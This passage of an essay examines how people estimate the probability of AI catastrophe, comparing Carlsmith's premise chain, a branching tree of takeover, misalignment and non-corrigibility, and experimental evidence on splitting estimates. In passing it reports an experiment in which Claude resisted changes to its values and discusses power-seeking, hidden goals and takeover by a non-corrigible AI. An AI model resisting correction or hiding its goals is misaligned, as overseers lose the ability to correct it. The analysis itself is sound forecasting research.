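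The main doubt about premise 2 in 2021 was whether anyone would need systems that plan and act for themselves. By 2025 several companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, under what Carlsmith called "unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressures". The 80% now looks low too, but less obviously, because strong incentives to build very capable AI are not quite the same as incentives to build APS systems.

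Premises 3 and 4 are still in dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual support for both is too weak. An AI system wouldn't necessarily pursue power at any cost, even if power is useful for almost any goal. For example, Thorstad doesn't rob banks, even though money would help with many goals, because other things matter too. A catastrophe would further require systems that want power so badly, or care so little about people, that they would accept disempowering everyone to get it. Thorstad finds no existing example of a misaligned system close to this, and notes that many of the standard examples involve very simple programs, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

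Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, citing the harm to people. This is some evidence that modern systems understand what people want much better than the old thought experiments assumed. It is weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system that was hiding its goals would give the same answer. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. That experiment recorded behaviour as well as stated intentions, but the behaviour was far less serious than causing the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4.

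### A tree with two ways to fail

Carlsmith's chain has one path to catastrophe, and the futures that leave it count as safe. A branching tree can have several paths. Growiec and Prettner build one from four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start.
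- p₄: if its goals are well aligned at first, it is *non-corrigible*, meaning that it won't correct them when circumstances change or an early mistake comes to light.

Catastrophe follows if the AI is misaligned at the start, or if it starts out aligned and can't be put right later. The probabilities of these two paths add up:

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second path to futures where the AI was aligned at first, so no future is counted twice. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% and the second 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A forecaster who multiplied only the probabilities of arrival, takeover and misalignment would get 12.5% and miss a third of the risk. In another of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%. The total is 48%, and nearly half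 of it comes from AI that was aligned at first.

The same formula can be written as

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)].

This form makes clear that people are safe after an AI takeover only if two things both go right. Adding another way to fail would raise the total probability, whereas adding another premise to a chain can only lower it or leave it the same. So the choice between a chain and a tree can raise or lower the estimate before anyone assigns probabilities.

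Growiec and Prettner chose their example values to match well-known people's p(doom) figures, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. The examples can't show which figure is right, but they do show how much a single total leaves out. Setting the probabilities of transformative AI, takeover, misalignment and non-corrigibility all to 50% gives a total of about 19%. So does setting the arrival of transformative AI to 100%, takeover and misalignment to 30%, and non-corrigibility to 50%. If transformative AI then arrives, someone with the first set of beliefs should double their estimate to about 38%, while someone with the second should keep theirs, because they had already assumed it would arrive.

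A tree can still omit routes to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner's tree assigns no risk to futures without an AI takeover, and they acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the true total risk higher.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Five years before Carlsmith's report, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky advised people never to estimate a probability by listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them. He argued that this produces a misleadingly small answer, and called it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith cites this criticism in his report, and his own caveats about the method are much the same.

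The main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%, and reported the result as 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% on prediction markets.

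Yudkowsky's charge has three parts:

- **Failing to condition.** Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had broken the chain rule by picturing the spring contests as they looked in 2015, not as they would look after Trump had already won four times. Even people who know the rule may not adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.
- **Avoiding extreme probabilities.** People tend to give middling probabilities, so with enough stages almost anything can look unlikely, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to list more. The markets' 74% implied something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky thought that numbers this high would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them.
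- **Ignoring alternative routes.** There may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article on the same argument, adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the probabilities were conditional and that there was only one likely route to revival. Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step, and Kaufman argued that this works much better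 than guessing the overall rate. Two disputed examples weren't enough to show whether splitting a question usually helps, so Kaufman asked readers for more.

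## What experiments show about splitting an estimate into parts

Kaufman wanted more evidence than two disputed examples, and psychologists had been collecting some since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, one group answers a question directly, another group estimates the parts, and the researchers compare both sets of answers with the truth. Most of the questions are about quantities, such as how much tobacco the United States produces in a year, because experimenters can look up the answers. Splitting turned very inaccurate estimates into good ones on some of these questions, but it made a mediocre estimate almost ten times worse on at least one.

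### Quantities with a known answer

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked each of 151 business school students up to five questions. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The rest estimated the US population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs a Polaroid owner used in a year, and the percentage of Polaroid film that was colour. Dividing the population by the family size and multiplying by the other four numbers gives an estimate of the packs used.

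The true figure was 51 million packs. In the first group of 50 students, the median error ratio was 21.1 for the direct answers and 2.1 for the split ones. Splitting reduced the ratio by less in two later groups, from 10.2 to 7.0 in one and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the other.

The split answers were significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons across all questions and groups, and slightly less accurate in only one. When the question was how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

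Splitting helped most with the quantities the students knew least about. They had a fair idea of the number of American families, and both methods missed it by a factor of only about 1.3. Hardly anyone could have known how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in to win a free rock concert. In one group, splitting this question cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148. The typical answer was still useless, since an error ratio of 148 could mean guessing 450,000 when the true number was 66.5 million.

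Two of the researchers and another professor chose the parts for the students, looking for ones that people would know something about. In a small side test, 11 students who had to split two questions themselves did worse than 11 who received a ready-made split, though the groups were too small to settle anything. Someone who writes their own premise chain for AI catastrophe is in the same position as the students who had to find their own split.

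By the early 1990s, research seemed to show that splitting was widely useful and carried little risk. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied when it stops working. They first reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting had helped on all nine questions about very large numbers that people were unsure of, but had made no overall difference on the other six. They then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten new questions. The table gives the geometric mean error ratio for each version.

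| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
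| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the estimate reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four ordinary ones. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The error clearly fell for the coin, the area of the US, car accidents and wheat, and clearly rose for Argentine immigrants.

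The largest improvement, a drop in the average error factor from 93.3 to 1.9 for car accidents, is probably overstated. MacGregor and Armstrong also report that a quarter of the split answers to that question were below about 1.2 million, which is too low by a factor of at least 20. Errors that large in a quarter of the answers would alone push the average above 2, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.

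There is less doubt that the direct answers were bad. Three-quarters were below 1.5 million, when the true figure was 24.1 million. The respondents agreed with each other fairly well on a number that was far too low. AI researchers have agreed on a median of 5% in one survey after another, and that number could also be far too low.

Splitting did more to prevent enormous errors than to produce accurate answers. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to be that close 39% of the time and were 11% of the time. Those who answered in parts expected to be that close 33% of the time and were 9% of the time, so they were a little less overconfident but came that close no more often.

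### When splitting works

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting an estimate successfully. The target has to be difficult to estimate directly. The parts have to be easier to estimate, meaning that people's errors on them are proportionally smaller. And the errors on different parts shouldn't tend to go in the same direction.

The last condition matters because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

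The wheat question met all three conditions. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't, because people's answers to each part were as widely spread as their answers to the whole, and multiplying the parts spread the answers out further. The 75th percentile was ten times the 25th among the direct answers and nearly 140 times the 25th among the answers calculated from the parts.

One of the parts was the US population. MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed that people would know it, but the median answer was off by a factor of about two. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) avoided this problem in *Divide and Conquer?* by telling their participants the population. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, those participants also rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole.

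Splitting a hard question into parts doesn't always improve the estimate. The direct answers on bank failures were off by a factor of ten, and splitting seems to have made them worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong counted a number as very large if it had seven or more digits. They admit that this is arbitrary, since changing miles to inches adds digits without making a distance any harder to judge. They also point out that very small numbers can be extreme, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. They expected people to overestimate such numbers, but none of their ten questions tested this. A true probability of AI catastrophe around 5% wouldn't be extreme in this sense, but one in a million would be, and splitting the estimate might then help by sparing people from having to think about such a small number.

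### From quantities to probabilities

A person who is unsure of a quantity can give a range of values with a probability for each part of the range. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) tested splitting on estimates of this kind. One of their questions was how much a chain of drugstores sold in Hawaii in 1986. MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting was more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits.

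Splitting an estimate into parts didn't help with ranges that were too narrow. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students how long they would take to write particular programs, both as a whole and subtask by subtask. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' estimates, among values they had considered nearly impossible. Neither breaking the work into subtasks nor training in estimation changed this, but a procedure that got the students to set generous upper and lower limits did help. Connolly and Dean attributed the problem to incomplete search, meaning roughly that people stop too early when they think about what could happen. Listing subtasks doesn't fix that if the list leaves out whatever causes the surprise.

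Splitting an estimate into parts that are added together can also make it less accurate. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many phone calls they had made at work. In every comparison, people over-reported more when they answered separate questions about different places or periods than when they answered a single question. The study tested memory rather than forecasting, but a tree that adds up the probabilities of several routes to catastrophe could overestimate the total in the same way if the forecaster sets each probability a little too high.

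An experiment by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, comes closer to forecasting a yes-or-no event. Graduate business students assessed probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. To take an invented example, suppose the question is whether Nairobi has more inhabitants than Madrid. A student might think it 60% likely that Nairobi has over four million. If it does, the student is 90% sure that it is the larger city, and if it doesn't, 20% sure. The answer is then

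0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

or 62%. Probabilities that the researchers calculated from conditional ones in this way were more accurate than direct ones. They were also more consistent when the students filled in the questionnaire again. That second result fits the theory in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, which derives the random error in a split estimate from the characteristics of its parts.

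This is good evidence that people can use conditional probabilities, but the calculation differs from a premise chain, which keeps only the branch where every premise comes true. This calculation counts both the branch where Nairobi has over four million people and the branch where it doesn't, so the answer must lie between 20% and 90%, and splitting the question further won't push it towards zero.

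The experiments on quantities resemble a premise chain about AI even less. A direct guess about the world's wheat harvest can be too low by a factor of a million. A p(doom) of 5% can be too high by any factor, but it can be too low by at most a factor of 20, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Splitting therefore has less room to correct a low estimate. A forecaster can also look up the population of the United States, but no reference work gives the chance that people would contain a misaligned AI system.

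Probabilities are also harder to test than quantities. A person's answer to one question about wheat is enough to show that they were wrong by a factor of 46. Comparing two methods of estimating probabilities takes many questions, because whether a single event happens is weak evidence of how accurate its estimated probability was.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether anyone has shown that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. The post relies on a review by Lawrence and colleagues (2006), who were surprised by how seldom researchers had compared split forecasts with direct forecasts from a control group. In one of the few comparisons they found, people extending a series of figures into the future did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately.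 In another, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and people did better when they estimated the effect of each event separately.

The review also cites a warning from the forecasting researchers Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or if making so many judgements tires people out. According to the review, many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith" or on the defensible record that splitting leaves.

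The forum post's author doubts that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern reveals much about multiplying probabilities, and I think most readers of Carlsmith's six premises would agree.

The post's title originally leaned against splitting, but it was changed after a commenter pointed out that the evidence on both sides was equally weak. Another commenter thought the only possible answer was "it depends", because splitting plainly helps with some questions, such as estimating the mass of the Earth.

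The author proposes filling the gap with an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. This would take each forecaster less than six hours, but the experiment would probably be too small to detect anything except a huge difference. An experiment with AI forecasters and 500 questions barely detected a difference between two methods.

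### Tests with AI forecasters

AI systems make these comparisons much easier to run. A researcher can have a model forecast hundreds of events by one method, then have the same model forecast them again by another method without access to its first answers.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of premise chains. It tested 38 prompts on four language models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December of that year. One prompt asked the model to break its forecast into key events or factors, estimate a probability for each and combine them. Compared with a plain request for a probability, this made the Brier score worse by 0.007. A similar prompt, which asked the model to estimate the main components and combine them, made it worse by 0.008. A prompt to split the time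 before the deadline into periods improved it by 0.008. These effects are small compared with the models' average scores, which were between 0.208 and 0.227, and none was statistically significant.

Two prompts for more elaborate reasoning about conditional probabilities clearly worsened the models' scores. One required the models to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information, which worsened the score by 0.030. The other, written by a superforecaster, required them to give two or three related claims, the odds of the event if each were true, and then the overall odds. It worsened the score by 0.023.

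The models' forecasts averaged 46.0% when the prompt had them break the forecast into events and 45.3% with the plain prompt. If the multiple-stage fallacy had affected these models, the first average should have been lower than the second. But the event prompt allowed the models to list alternative routes as well as necessary steps, and many of the questions involved few or no stages. One question was whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than a week earlier.

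Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had more success with a looser kind of splitting. For each of 500 questions about events in late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would be informative. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched these and gave a probability for each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read the results alongside the original research and made a final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the 500 questions, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

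A model read the subforecasts and then judged the whole question at once, rather than multiplying them together. GPT-5 also did extra research for the subquestions two days after the original research, so some of the gain may have come from having more or fresher information.

Bosse and colleagues also divided the Brier score into components. With subquestions, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but its forecasts became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. In the full set of 1,499 questions, from which the 500 came, only 29% of the events happened, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. On questions like these, a method that modestly lowered every forecast would improve the score. A premise chain that makes estimates too low could therefore do well in such a test and still understate the probability of AI catastrophe.

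Two systems from September 2026 split up the evidence rather than the event, and use a formula to reach the final number. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same collected evidence in two ways. In the direct version, the model read everything and made a forecast. In the split version, the system began with a prior, which is a probability assigned before looking at the evidence. The model then judged separately how strongly each item supported each possible answer, and a formula combined these judgements with the prior. The tasks included searches for existing facts as well as forecasts.

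Chen and colleagues found that the split version chose the right answer more often than the direct version with all five models they tested. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was better with three models and very slightly worse with the other two. On a subset they examined more closely, the direct version scored 0.269 and the split version scored 0.206. Some of this improvement came from the prior, since the direct version improved to 0.251 when given the same one. Without a prior, the split version scored 0.281, worse than the direct version's 0.269.

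The system also grouped items that came from the same source, so that three articles quoting one report would not count three times. When Chen and colleagues removed this step, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Counting one source several times is much like multiplying the probabilities of premises whose errors are correlated.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had models calculate a base probability, for example from how much a share price usually moves, and then adjust it for other factors. Each factor multiplies the odds, so news that doubles them raises a base probability of 20% (odds of 0.25) to 33% (odds of 0.5). With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 when it searched the web and gave a number in the usual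 way. The market's prices scored 0.149.

Cao and colleagues also tested what the formula adds. The model's score went from 0.076 to 0.082 when it weighed all the factors in prose instead of multiplying, and also when it skipped a check for overlapping factors. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the test covered only 37 events, too few to rule out luck.

These results give some support to combining the parts of an estimate by arithmetic. They don't carry over easily to a premise chain, because a piece of evidence can raise or lower the odds, while another premise can never raise the product. The base probability is also an obstacle, because it can be calculated for share prices from their long history, but AI catastrophe has no such history.

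In most of the experiments with people, the researchers supplied the parts. AI systems can name their own, but perhaps not the ones that affect their forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict the sub-questions on which a set of forecasts would disagree, then compared many forecasts of the same event to find the actual disagreements. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the predictions matched the disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. For one game, a model named free-throw shooting, while the forecasts differed on matters such as how many times one team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. The predicted sub-questions weren't necessarily bad, since forecasts can disagree about something that doesn't decide the game. But a list of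 premises drawn up in advance may leave out whatever is affecting the forecaster's estimate.

### AI catastrophe and the three conditions

The probability of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate directly. People's p(doom) figures vary widely and change depending on how the question is asked.

Only some parts are easier to estimate than the whole question. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing how much people's answers vary for the whole question and for each part, and estimating the whole directly if its answers vary less. Carlsmith's premise that advanced AI systems will be possible by 2070 does well on this test because the arrival dates that Growiec and Prettner collected all fall well before then. Forecasters also have years of data on AI progress to work from.

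The premises about how hard it is to build safe systems, and whether people could contain dangerous ones, look no easier to judge than the original question. They may be harder, because people have to judge each one assuming that the earlier premises are true. The premise that advanced AI is coming is easier, but once people put its probability close to 100%, nearly all the uncertainty is in the harder premises.

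A premise chain about AI is most likely to fail the condition that errors be uncorrelated. One person usually supplies all the numbers, and the same reading and temperament influence each one. A general habit of using large or small numbers could affect every premise. Such a habit is one possible explanation for the correlated risk figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

Carlsmith's range shows how much it could matter whether errors in the premises are independent. His low product is 1% and his high one is 40%, and with six equal premises, each would have to change by less than a factor of two to move the product from one to the other. The product's range would cover the full factor of 40 if all six errors went in the same direction, but only a factor of four or five if they were independent, because they would partly cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking a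 different expert about each part of a split estimate, which would at least keep one person's pessimism or optimism from affecting all six premises.

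## How underconfident premises distort the product

Asking a different expert about each premise wouldn't help if they all tended to answer too close to 50%. This tendency was part of Yudkowsky's criticism of premise chains. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites Yudkowsky and two other writers, AronT and Gwern, as arguing that multiplying the probabilities of premises reliably underestimates the probability of events. Whether underconfidence has this effect depends on how likely the premises really are.

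### Why answers drift towards 50%

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people judge how likely something is by counting examples in memory. Someone asked how often it is cloudy in Ireland might recall 100 days and count the cloudy ones. Memory is unreliable, so for each day there is a small probability, d, of getting it wrong. If the true share of cloudy days is p, the average answer is

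(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The first term is for cloudy days the person remembers correctly, and the second is for clear days the person misremembers as cloudy. Suppose 95 of the 100 days were cloudy and d is 0.1. On average the person counts 85.5 of the cloudy days, adds half a clear day by mistake, and answers 86%. The mistakes don't cancel, because there are 19 times as many cloudy days to misremember as clear ones. They would cancel only if half the days were cloudy. Answers are too low on average when the true probability is above 50% and too high when it is below.

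To test this, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. They asked 83 people for the probability that a random day in Ireland would be, for example, cloudy, cold, both cloudy and cold, and at least one of the two. The sum of the first two probabilities minus the sum of the other two should equal zero. Under the model, people's average answers should also give zero, even though each answer is biased. Across 12 pairs of weather conditions, the average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of their judgements about pairs.

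A second experiment, with 66 students, included sums in which some of the error should remain. The probability of "cold and windy" plus that of "cold and not windy" should equal the probability of "cold", but under the model the sum of the two answers should be too high by d. Four such sums were between 22.5 and 26.5 points too high. Two others, which should have been too high by 2d, were 48.7 and 52.7 points too high. Tversky and Kahneman's proposal that people judge by resemblance does not readily explain errors this regular. Two other combinations should have averaged zero, but one averaged −3.9 and the other 3.8. The average was close to zero, at −0.01, only when Costello and Watts pooled the two.

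These results imply a d of about 0.25, which can't apply to every question. In the model, the average answer is never below d, but the average probability AI researchers gave for extinction or similar disempowerment in 2023 was 16.2%. People's answers must therefore be less noisy on some questions than on others. Costello and Watts call it somewhat unrealistic to assume the same d for a combination of events as for a single event.

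Their model also doesn't cover conditional probabilities, which a premise chain needs, and nobody has memories of AI catastrophes to count. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives a rival account that is easier to apply here, because in it people can imagine cases as well as remember them. People can imagine only a few cases, so they hedge. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. In this account, the person adds a small number β to both the count of hits and the count of misses. With β = 1, one hit out of one throw becomes two out of three, or 67%.

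If a person imagines N cases, their average answer is (Np + β) / (N + 2β). This is Costello and Watts's formula with d = β / (N + 2β), so imagining eight cases with β = 1 has the same effect as setting d to 0.1. The two models therefore give the same average answers for single events and combinations, but different answers for conditional probabilities. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their model, the sampler, fitted people's average answers better. The models also differ in how much a person's answers should vary when the question is repeated. Costello and Watts's model implies the same variation at every probability, while the sampler, according to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), implies more variation for middling probabilities than for extreme ones.

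### Six premises at d = 0.1

The table applies the formula to a chain of six equally likely premises. The calculation assumes that the formula also holds for conditional probabilities and that errors on different premises are independent. The direct estimate comes from applying the same formula once, to the probability that all six are true.

| True probability of each premise | Average answer for each | True probability of all six | Premise chain | Direct estimate |
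|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
| 60% | 58% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 14% |
| 40% | 42% | 0.41% | 0.55% | 10% |

Yudkowsky's criticism is right when every premise is very likely. Each premise estimate is only nine points too low, but multiplying them gives 40% instead of the correct 74%. The direct estimate is off by only five points. When each premise has a probability of 60%, the product is still slightly too low, but the direct estimate is about three times too high, which is consistent with the evidence that people overestimate conjunctions.

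For six equal premises at this d, the chain is more accurate than the direct estimate when the true probability is below about 18%, and less accurate above that. Nobody knows whether the probability of AI catastrophe is above or below 18%. People who already think it is low have a reason to trust the chain, and those who think it is high have a reason to trust the direct estimate, so each group will tend to get an answer that supports its existing view.

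The comparison also depends on using the same d for both methods. A whole catastrophe may be harder to picture than one premise, which could make direct estimates noisier. If d were 0.25 for the direct estimate, its averages in the first two rows would be 62% and 27%. The direct estimate would still be more accurate than the chain in the first row, but in the second it would be almost six times the correct value.

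The last row of the table shows the opposite of the usual complaint. When the true probability of each premise is below 50%, the answers are too high, and so is their product. The error grows as the premises become less likely. When each premise has a true probability of 20%, the average answer is 26% and the product is nearly five times its true value.

Real chains usually mix likely and unlikely premises, so some of the errors cancel. Carlsmith's six numbers were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Suppose they were average answers from someone with a d of 0.05, since at 0.1 no average could be as high as 95%. Reversing the formula gives corrected values of about 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, which multiply to 5.6%. Carlsmith's product was 5.1%, so underconfidence of this size would have lowered it only slightly.

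The same bias can instead inflate the total in a tree that adds up the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe. Suppose a person estimates the probabilities of several events that can't happen together. Under Costello and Watts's formula, the sum is larger than the same person's direct estimate of the probability that any of them happens, on average by d for every event after the first. With four routes and a d of 0.1, the difference is 30 percentage points, so a tree with many unlikely branches could greatly exaggerate the danger.

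### Random error

A person's answer also varies from one occasion to the next. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* analyses estimates that are split into parts. Each part adds to the final answer's error roughly its own error multiplied by a weight, which is how far the final answer moves when that part moves by one point.

Take the invented Nairobi question again. The student's answers were 60% that the city had over four million inhabitants, then 90% that it was larger than Madrid if it did and 20% if it didn't, for a total of 62%. Suppose each of these three numbers has a typical random error of ten points, as a direct answer would. An error in the 90% has a weight of 0.6, and an error in the 20% has a weight of 0.4. An error in the 60% has a weight of 0.7, because it shifts probability between the 90% case and the 20% case. Independent errors combine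 through their squares:

√(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.

The split answer therefore has an error of about ten points, the same as the direct answer. If the two conditional answers were 70% and 50% instead, the total would still be 62%, but the last weight would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, and the random error would be about a quarter smaller than that of a direct answer. Knowing Nairobi's population would then make little difference to the answer, so the student would be close to averaging two judgements of the same thing, which cancels some of the noise.

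In *Elicitation of Expert Knowledge for Engineering Risk Analysis*, Ranasinghe summarises the general finding that splitting an estimate can reduce random error even if people judge the parts no more precisely than the whole, but that adding events helps only up to a point. Each extra event makes the result depend less on any one judgement, but it also requires another uncertain number.

In a premise chain, an error in one premise changes the product by that error multiplied by all the other premises. With six premises at 60%, the multiplier is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so independent errors of five points on each premise produce an error of only about one point in the product. With six premises at 95%, the multiplier is about 0.77 and the error in the product is about 9.5 points, almost twice that of a direct estimate that is off by five points. Like the drift towards 50%, random error distorts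 the chain less than the direct estimate when the answer is low, and more when it is high.

Some people are overconfident, which would distort a premise chain in the opposite direction. If six premises are each 80% likely and a forecaster calls each of them 90% likely, the chain gives 53% when the true probability is 26%. The business students who answered 32 general-knowledge questions in one experiment were overconfident, and *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* attributes the success of splitting there partly to a reduction in random error and partly to a reduction in overly extreme answers. Before correcting a chain for underconfidence, one would need to know that its author was underconfident on questions of that kind.

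### The number of premises

Underconfident people can lower their answer just by splitting the question into more premises. The next table keeps the true probability fixed and divides it among different numbers of equally likely premises, again with a d of 0.1. A chain with one premise is a direct estimate.

| Premises | Average product if the truth is 50% | Average product if the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|
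| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 44% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 0.9% |

When the true probability is 5%, splitting the question into five premises happens to give about the right answer, because two errors offset each other. When it is 50%, any split makes the answer worse, so no number of premises suits both cases.

A recent exchange about AI risk turned on this problem. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misaligned AI at 2.6%, by multiplying five probabilities:

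- People build artificial superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to make them safe: 30%.
- More sophisticated alignment methods fail too: 30%.
- People don't shut the AI down after a near miss: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone: 80%.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied to it in advance. He wrote that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that a story deserves scepticism when it has several controversial steps. Even a 90% chance of things going wrong at every stage would give only 59% overall, and 80% would give about one in three.

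Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that people can mean to condition on the earlier stages and still fail to do it. Harms objected in particular to the review's remark that, from the outside, many of the steps look quite uncertain. Someone who falls back on a vague, moderate number at each step can get almost any overall probability. Harms's example was a person who divides the next hundred years into single years and supposes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, given that it survived the year before. That sounds cautious for any single year, but it implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. Dividing either outcome, survival or catastrophe, into many steps can make that outcome look unlikely.

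The 59% is also less informative than it looks. At a d of 0.1, a premise that is certain gets an average answer of 90%, so five such premises would multiply to 59%. The figure is sound if 90% is a considered judgement about each premise. If 90% is instead the highest answer a person will give, the figure mostly reflects the number of premises, and ten would lower it to 35%.

But underconfidence doesn't explain Bentham's Bulldog's own estimate. Three of his five numbers are below 50%, so the formula implies that they are too high. Reversing the formula with d = 0.1 changes his numbers to 100%, 25%, 25%, 37.5% and 87.5%, and lowers their product from 2.6% to about 2.1%. To reach a much higher figure, a critic has to argue that he was wrong about alignment and near misses, that he didn't condition properly, or that he left out other routes to catastrophe, and Harms argues all three.

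Bentham's Bulldog is also right that a story should become less probable as it acquires more conditions. He points out that people often forget to multiply at all, and Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. But a longer list doesn't always contain more conditions. Adding a new requirement should lower the product unless that requirement is certain, while splitting an existing premise in two should leave the product unchanged. Someone who gives a premise 60% and then splits it could give the halves 75% and 80%, which multiply to 60%. If 70% seems right for each half, the product is 49%, and at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. A forecaster can check for this inconsistency without knowing the true answer by estimating a premise both whole and in parts and comparing the results.

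### When each premise is itself uncertain

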